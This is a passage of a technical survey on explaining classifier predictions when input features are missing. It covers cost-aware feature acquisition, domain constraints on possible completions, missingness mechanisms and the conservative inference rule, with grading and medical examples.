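McTavish and colleagues gave each feature a random cost from 1 to 10 and trained 50 trees on resampled versions of each dataset. They compared the learned strategy with following the tree's path and with acquiring every feature in the tree. The learned strategy had the lowest average cost on all four main datasets. It also reduced the cost on every additional dataset except one, whose tree had only a single test and so offered no choice. The predictions were the same in every case, so the lower cost did not reduce accuracy.

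They also tried a simpler strategy of buying the cheapest unknown feature in the tree, one after another, until the prediction was guaranteed. This sometimes cost much less than following the path, but on other datasets it cost almost as much as buying every feature. That can happen when the cheap features rarely help to settle the prediction.

Even trees that another program had optimised for low cost could sometimes be evaluated at lower cost by checking features in a different order. That program minimised the cost of following the tree from the top, subject to limits on the tree's size. A larger tree that computes the same function may test features in an order that costs less, and the learned strategy can follow that order while users still see the small tree. In a few settings, however, the learned strategy cost very slightly more than following the tree from the top.

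In practice, an MRI scan may be routine for one patient and dangerous for another, but the method assumes that each feature has the same cost for everyone. Some values cannot be obtained at all, such as the mark on a lost exam script. Requiring a guarantee can also waste money. For the student with (7, u, u, 8), it would mean obtaining at least one more mark to rule out a 1 in 1,200 chance of an A.

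### What remains to be measured

A good first study would use the incomplete credit records that McTavish and colleagues discarded. For each applicant, a researcher could compute every prediction possible given the missing values, then report how often there is only one possible class, broken down by which features are missing. Exact checks are fast for decision trees and other simple classifiers, while forests would need a solver. Exact checks may be too slow for large neural networks, so the researcher could instead run the network on a sample of the ways to fill in the missing values. Two different classes in the sample would prove that the missing values can change the prediction. If only one class appears, an untested completion could still give another, so sampling gives an upper limit on the share of guaranteed predictions.

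Measuring how often imputation gives the wrong class requires the true values. A hospital could obtain them by giving a random sample of patients a test it normally omits, provided the test is safe and the patients consent. Comparing the predictions before and after the test would show how often the missing result mattered. Recording the cost of the test would show how much it would cost to settle the remaining cases.

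If many predictions stayed the same however the missing values were filled in, explanations that hold for every completion would be a good choice. If the missing values could often change the prediction, but imputing them rarely gave the wrong class, it would be more useful to weight the completions by probability. If imputation often gave the wrong class, that would be a reason to obtain the missing values before deciding.

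## Which completions should count as possible?

Whether a prediction is guaranteed depends on which completions count as possible. The definitions so far allow every combination of values from the features' domains, including a pregnant man or a patient on two drugs that no doctor prescribes together. Such combinations can make a prediction look uncertain even when every realistic completion gives the same result. Excluding them requires knowledge from outside the classifier, and if that knowledge is wrong, the guarantee can fail.

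Domain constraints, which specify which combinations of feature values can occur, can narrow the set of possible completions. The reason a value is missing can also help, because it can reveal something about that value.

### Ruling out combinations that cannot occur

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on inputs that cannot occur, so that an explanation has to hold only for the others. Béjar and colleagues give the version for missing values. A set W of known features is sufficient for a target set T if

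for every x in 𝔽: if x satisfies the constraints and xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in W, then κ(x) is in T.

The same restriction applies to the set of possible predictions, which can only shrink.

The student with (5, 10, 5, u) gets an A if her project mark is at least 9 and a B otherwise. If the school caps project marks at 8, the set of possible predictions shrinks from {A, B} to {B}. The explanation is still {Q, X}, but these two marks now guarantee exactly a B rather than a B or better.

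A constraint can also link features. Suppose only students who score at least 6 in the quiz may do a project. Her quiz mark is 5, so her project mark must be 0. The record therefore has only one completion, and the grade is again a B.

Existing programs can compute these explanations after a small change. Gorji and Rubin prove that it is enough to assign every impossible input the class being explained, because no impossible input can then be a counterexample. Assigning impossible inputs the opposite class produces the longest explanations, because each explanation must then also guarantee that the input is possible.

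Excluding impossible completions shortened an explanation in a test on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, based on 6,945 patients. The data encode each patient's age group as seven yes/no features, exactly one of which is true, and encode other categories the same way. For one patient, the explanation that ignores these constraints has four conditions, two of which exclude age groups 6 and 7. With the constraints, "age group 1" can replace those two, leaving three conditions. If impossible inputs are instead assigned the opposite class, the explanation has at least 25 conditions.

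The shorter explanation covers only age group 1, while the longer one covers groups 1 to 5, so the shorter one is not clearly better. Both are valid under the constraint, and Gorji and Rubin's method returns both.

Constraints never make the shortest explanation longer. A set that is sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient for the possible ones, so every explanation without constraints contains an explanation with them. But constraints can increase the number of explanations. For a student with the full marks (5, 10, 5, 8), the only explanation without the cap is {Q, R}, and the cap adds {Q, X}. In another test, a tree predicted whether player X had won a game of noughts and crosses. One board had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 once the researchers excluded boards with both symbols in one square, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

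### Missing constraints and false ones

For abductive explanations, leaving out a true constraint is safer than including a false one. The omission may make explanations longer than necessary and add classes that cannot occur to the set of possible predictions, but every guarantee still holds. A false constraint can produce a false guarantee. For example, if one supervisor ignores the cap and awards a 9, the student whose explanation guaranteed a B gets an A.

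For contrastive explanations, leaving out a constraint is the riskier mistake. Without the cap, {R} is a contrastive explanation for the student with (5, 10, 5, 8), because a higher project mark would have earned her an A. But the cap rules out a higher project mark, so she could never have made the change that the explanation describes.

Gorji and Rubin assume that constraints are hard, meaning that no data will ever violate them. This assumption is safe for the age groups, because the encoding ensures that exactly one feature is true. It is less safe for their example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together, because medical practice can change.

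Constraints can also make the computation harder. The fast test for decision trees is no longer enough because it checks each feature separately, and a solver may have to search for a combination of values that satisfies all the constraints. The two-run shortcut for monotonic classifiers still proves that the prediction is certain if both runs agree. If they disagree, the prediction may still be certain, because the lowest or highest completion may be impossible under the constraints.

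### Explanations that hold only because of a constraint

Cooper and Amgoud (2023) argue in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* that excluding impossible inputs is not enough. The constraint that men cannot be pregnant also implies that anyone who is pregnant is a woman, and such implications create explanations of little value.

Suppose a classifier outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Its output for a pregnant woman then has two explanations, {woman} and {pregnant}. The second is redundant because the first covers every case that the second does.

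Other explanations are superfluous, meaning that they cite a feature the classifier does not use. If a classifier uses only sex and outputs yes for a pregnant woman, {pregnant} is a valid explanation of that output only because the constraint rules out pregnant men.

A single prediction can have a huge number of explanations when only completions that satisfy a constraint count as possible. Suppose a classifier has 21 yes/no features and its output copies the last one, and a constraint makes the last feature true exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. If all 21 are true, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the prediction. That makes 184,756 explanations, besides the one that cites the last feature.

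To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. The only explanation left is {woman} for the pregnant woman and the last feature for the classifier with 21 features. Two refinements remove unnecessary features from the remaining explanations and keep just one of any group with identical coverage.

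The remedy makes the search harder. For an arbitrary classifier whose inner workings are known, with n features, the worst cases are:

| Kind of explanation | Checking a candidate | Finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set | coNP-complete | trivial (take all features) |
| Abductive | polynomial number of solver calls | polynomial number of solver calls |
| Coverage-based | Π₂ᵖ-complete | n checks of candidates |
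| Abductive, from m sample cases | about m × n² steps | about m × n² steps |
| Coverage-based, from m sample cases | about m² × n steps | about m² × n² steps |

Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than the problems a satisfiability solver handles. To confirm that an explanation has maximal coverage, a program must rule out every candidate with larger coverage by finding a separate counterexample for each. The two refinements stay in the same complexity class.

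The last two rows avoid this difficulty by checking only a sample of cases, such as the training data. This works even for a classifier that the user can run but not inspect. But it assumes that no input outside the sample can occur, which is a very strong constraint. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate the problem with a classifier for mammals. If the sample contains no platypus, "feeds its young milk" can explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "lays eggs" can explain why an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations guarantee opposite classes for it.

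Missing values change which explanations count as superfluous. Suppose a record states that a patient is pregnant but omits her sex, and the classifier uses only sex. The constraint that pregnant patients are women determines the missing value and therefore the prediction. {woman} has the larger coverage, but it uses a value missing from the record. {pregnant} is the only explanation that uses a known value, and it correctly describes how we can tell what the classifier will predict. For incomplete inputs, we should therefore compare coverage only among explanations made of known values.

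### What a blank can mean

Domain constraints apply to every record, but the reason a value is missing can rule out completions for a particular record. Suppose the project mark in (5, 10, 5, u) is blank because the student opted out. Her project mark is then 0, so she is certain to get a B. If nobody has marked the project yet, she may get an A or a B, even though the classifier and her known marks are the same.

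The explanation changes too. If she opted out, {Q, X, R} explains why she gets exactly a B, and the opt-out is one of those three facts. If the project is still unmarked, {Q, X} explains only why she gets a B or better.

Most gaps are less clear-cut than an opt-out, and the reason only makes some values more likely than others. Statisticians distinguish three types of missingness mechanism, which *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) defines by what the probability of a gap depends on. In terms of completions, they are:

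- Missing completely at random: this pattern of gaps is equally likely for every full input. For example, a fire destroys some of the exam scripts.
- Missing at random: the pattern may depend on the known values, but it is equally likely for every completion of the record. For example, examiners mark the projects of students with low exam marks first and have not finished.
- Missing not at random: the pattern is more likely for some completions than for others. For example, students with weak projects tend not to hand them in.

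Singh and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show when the reason matters. For a completion v of the record z,

Pr(v | z and the pattern of gaps) is proportional to Pr(v | z) × Pr(the pattern of gaps | v).

If values are missing at random, the last factor is the same for every completion and cancels out. We then need only the known values and don't have to know how the gaps arose.

Suppose that every project mark from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so the student with (5, 10, 5, u) has a 0.1 chance of an A if her mark is missing at random. Now suppose the school sends projects that deserve 9 or more to a second examiner, so that 90% of them are still unmarked, compared with 10% of the rest. The probability of an A given the blank is

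(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

The blank raises her chance of an A from 10% to 50%. But Singh and colleagues point out that the last factor in the formula cannot be learned from incomplete records alone, because those records don't contain the missing values.

The factor does cancel out in one common situation, when someone decides which tests to run using only the results already in the record. The missing values cannot have influenced that choice, so they are missing at random. A program that chooses tests usually meets this condition, but a doctor may not, because she also sees how pale the patient is, which may not be recorded.

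Even when values are missing at random, an estimate of Pr(v | z) can be wrong if it comes from incomplete training records. In an example from Singh and colleagues, two yes/no features agree 80% of the time. The first is always recorded, but the second is recorded much more often when the first is a yes, say 90% of the time rather than 10%. Among all cases where the second feature is a no, the first is also a no in 80%. Among the cases where that no was recorded, the first is a no in only 31%. A model trained on these records to predict the first feature from the second would learn 31% instead of 80%.

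### Keeping every completion when the reason is unknown

Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, argue that people too often assume values are missing at random. Many gaps arise in communication, where people may deliberately leave something out as part of the message. This behaviour can vary from case to case, and researchers usually cannot detect it from incomplete data.

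Their conservative inference rule divides the missing features into two groups. If a feature is missing at random, the rule averages over its possible values as usual. If nobody knows why it is missing, the rule tries every possible value and reports the lowest and highest resulting probability:

lowest Pr(c) = the minimum of Pr(c | known values, y) over all possible values y of the features missing for unknown reasons.

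The highest probability is the corresponding maximum. The rule skips combinations with zero probability, so it respects domain constraints. If the reason for every missing value is unknown and the classifier assigns one class to each full input, the lowest probability of a class is 1 exactly when all possible completions get that class. In that case the rule gives the same guarantee as the strict method that checks every completion.

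Consider a student with (5, u, 5, u), who is missing both the exam and the project mark. Suppose all marks are equally likely and the two missing marks are independent. Her chance of at least a B depends on what the school knows about the gaps:

| Exam mark | Project mark | Probability of at least a B |
|---|---|---|
| missing at random | missing at random | 0.42 |
| missing at random | unknown reason | 0.17 to 1 |
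| unknown reason | unknown reason | 0 to 1 |

The middle row applies if a fire destroyed the exam script but nobody knows why the project mark is blank. With a project mark of 0 she needs at least about 8.3 in the exam, and with a project mark of 7 or more she is sure of a B. An earlier version of the rule, by De Cooman and Zaffalon, treated every gap the way the last row does, so it could not use the information about the fire.

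#### A patient who smokes or has been to Asia

Zaffalon and Miranda defend the rule with an invented medical case. A patient is short of breath but has no sign of bronchitis. A junior doctor asked about smoking and a recent trip to Asia, but did not ask clearly enough and learned only that exactly one of them applied. A probabilistic model gives these results:

| Assumption | Cancer | Tuberculosis |
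|---|---|---|
| Been to Asia, non-smoker | 0.052 | 0.258 |
| Smoker, not been to Asia | 0.423 | 0.042 |
| Information missing at random | 0.418 | 0.045 |

The conservative rule keeps the first two rows, so the senior doctor cannot decide between the diseases and asks the patient again. The patient has been to Asia, his X-ray is abnormal, and the probability of tuberculosis rises to 0.754. A doctor who assumed that the information was missing at random would have suspected cancer. She might have ordered the X-ray without asking again, and the abnormal result would have raised her probability of cancer to 0.859 and led to the wrong diagnosis.

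The example shows that asking can help, but not that the missing-at-random assumption was wrong. In the model, half of all patients smoke and only 1% have been to Asia. If the vague report was equally likely for both groups, only about one in 70 patients with this record is a traveller. The third row would then be right on average, and this patient would be a rare exception. For tuberculosis to be the more likely disease before the X-ray, travellers would have to be about 130 times as likely as smokers to have such a report.

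This calculation suggests a compromise between assuming that the reason for the gap is irrelevant and allowing for any reason at all. A doctor can work out how strongly the gap would have to depend on the missing value to change the decision. A factor of 130 is hard to believe if unclear questions were the only cause of the vague report, but perhaps not if travellers had a strong motive to hide their trips. The conservative rule allows a factor of any size. Still, asking a question takes so little effort that even a small chance of a mistaken diagnosis is a good reason to ask.

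The rule can also take a lot of computation. For Bayesian networks, the type of model in this example, the problem is NP-hard, although approximate methods can handle large networks.

### Learning from the pattern of gaps

Catoire and colleagues argue for using the pattern of missing values as evidence. They distinguish the probability of an outcome given only the known values from its probability given both the known values and that pattern. The second uses more information, so it allows more accurate predictions. It can also be learned whatever mechanism causes the gaps, for example by training a separate model for each pattern.

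Catoire and colleagues predict something different from Singh and colleagues, so both results can hold. A model can learn to predict outcomes for patients with a given pattern of gaps because past records show how such patients fared. Learning the missing values themselves requires further assumptions, because the records don't contain them. A fixed classifier's prediction for the full input depends on those values. Catoire and colleagues' result therefore supports training a new model that accepts gaps, but it doesn't establish which completions of a record are possible for the fixed classifier.

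Their simulations support the theory. Under five missing-data mechanisms, methods that used the pattern of missing values came close to the best achievable accuracy. Methods that ignored the pattern did equally well when values were missing at random, but less well when the pattern carried information about the outcome.

Their evidence from real patients is weaker. They predicted severe injury in 678 accident victims at a hospital in Bordeaux, 254 of whom had at least one missing value. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Separate models for each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, and multiple imputation scored 0.228. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, and predicting that same risk for everyone would score about 0.170, which is better than multiple imputation. This suggests a problem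 with how the model was fitted rather than with ignoring which values were missing. Most of the separate models' advantage also came from patients with complete data, and these models did worse than imputation for every pattern that occurred in 45 or fewer patients.

The same data show how easy it is to guess wrongly why values are missing. In this hospital, information on low oxygen was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and only 13.7% of the others, so a missing value was a bad sign. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may not measure oxygen levels in patients who seem stable, which would produce the opposite pattern.

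A model that relies on gaps can also fail when recording habits change. If the hospital starts to measure everyone's oxygen, a gap no longer means what it did in the training data. Catoire and colleagues call this a missingness shift, and note that a correct model based only on the known values would not be affected. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) also predicts that models that use the pattern of gaps will be less robust to such shifts. It proposes a test in which gaps depend on the data during training but are absent or completely random afterwards, as might happen when sensors replace manual records.

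### How to settle a particular case

Each treatment of a gap depends on an assumption that someone can check, at least in part:

| Treatment | Assumption | Error if it is false | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every value in the domain | the domain contains the true value | a false guarantee | the limits that the form or instrument enforces |
| Apply a domain constraint | the excluded combinations never occur | a false guarantee | the rule behind the constraint, and any violations in past records |
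| Ignore the reason for the gap | the gap is equally likely for every completion | probabilities that are too high or too low | true values recovered for a random sample of gaps |
| Use the pattern of gaps | gaps arise the same way as in the training data | misleading predictions | changes in recording rules or in the share of missing values |

The conservative rule depends on the first assumption when the reason for a gap is unknown, and on the third otherwise. If a gap with an unknown reason is actually random, the rule's range of probabilities is still correct but wider than necessary.

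The school could pick 300 past blank project marks at random and look up what happened. If even one student had handed in a project, a blank does not always mean an opt-out, and an A remains possible. If all 300 had opted out, probably fewer than 1% of blanks have another cause, since a higher share would produce this result less than 5% of the time. That is enough for an explanation that only has to hold with a probability of, say, 0.95, but a guarantee would require a system that rejects a blank unless the student has formally opted out.
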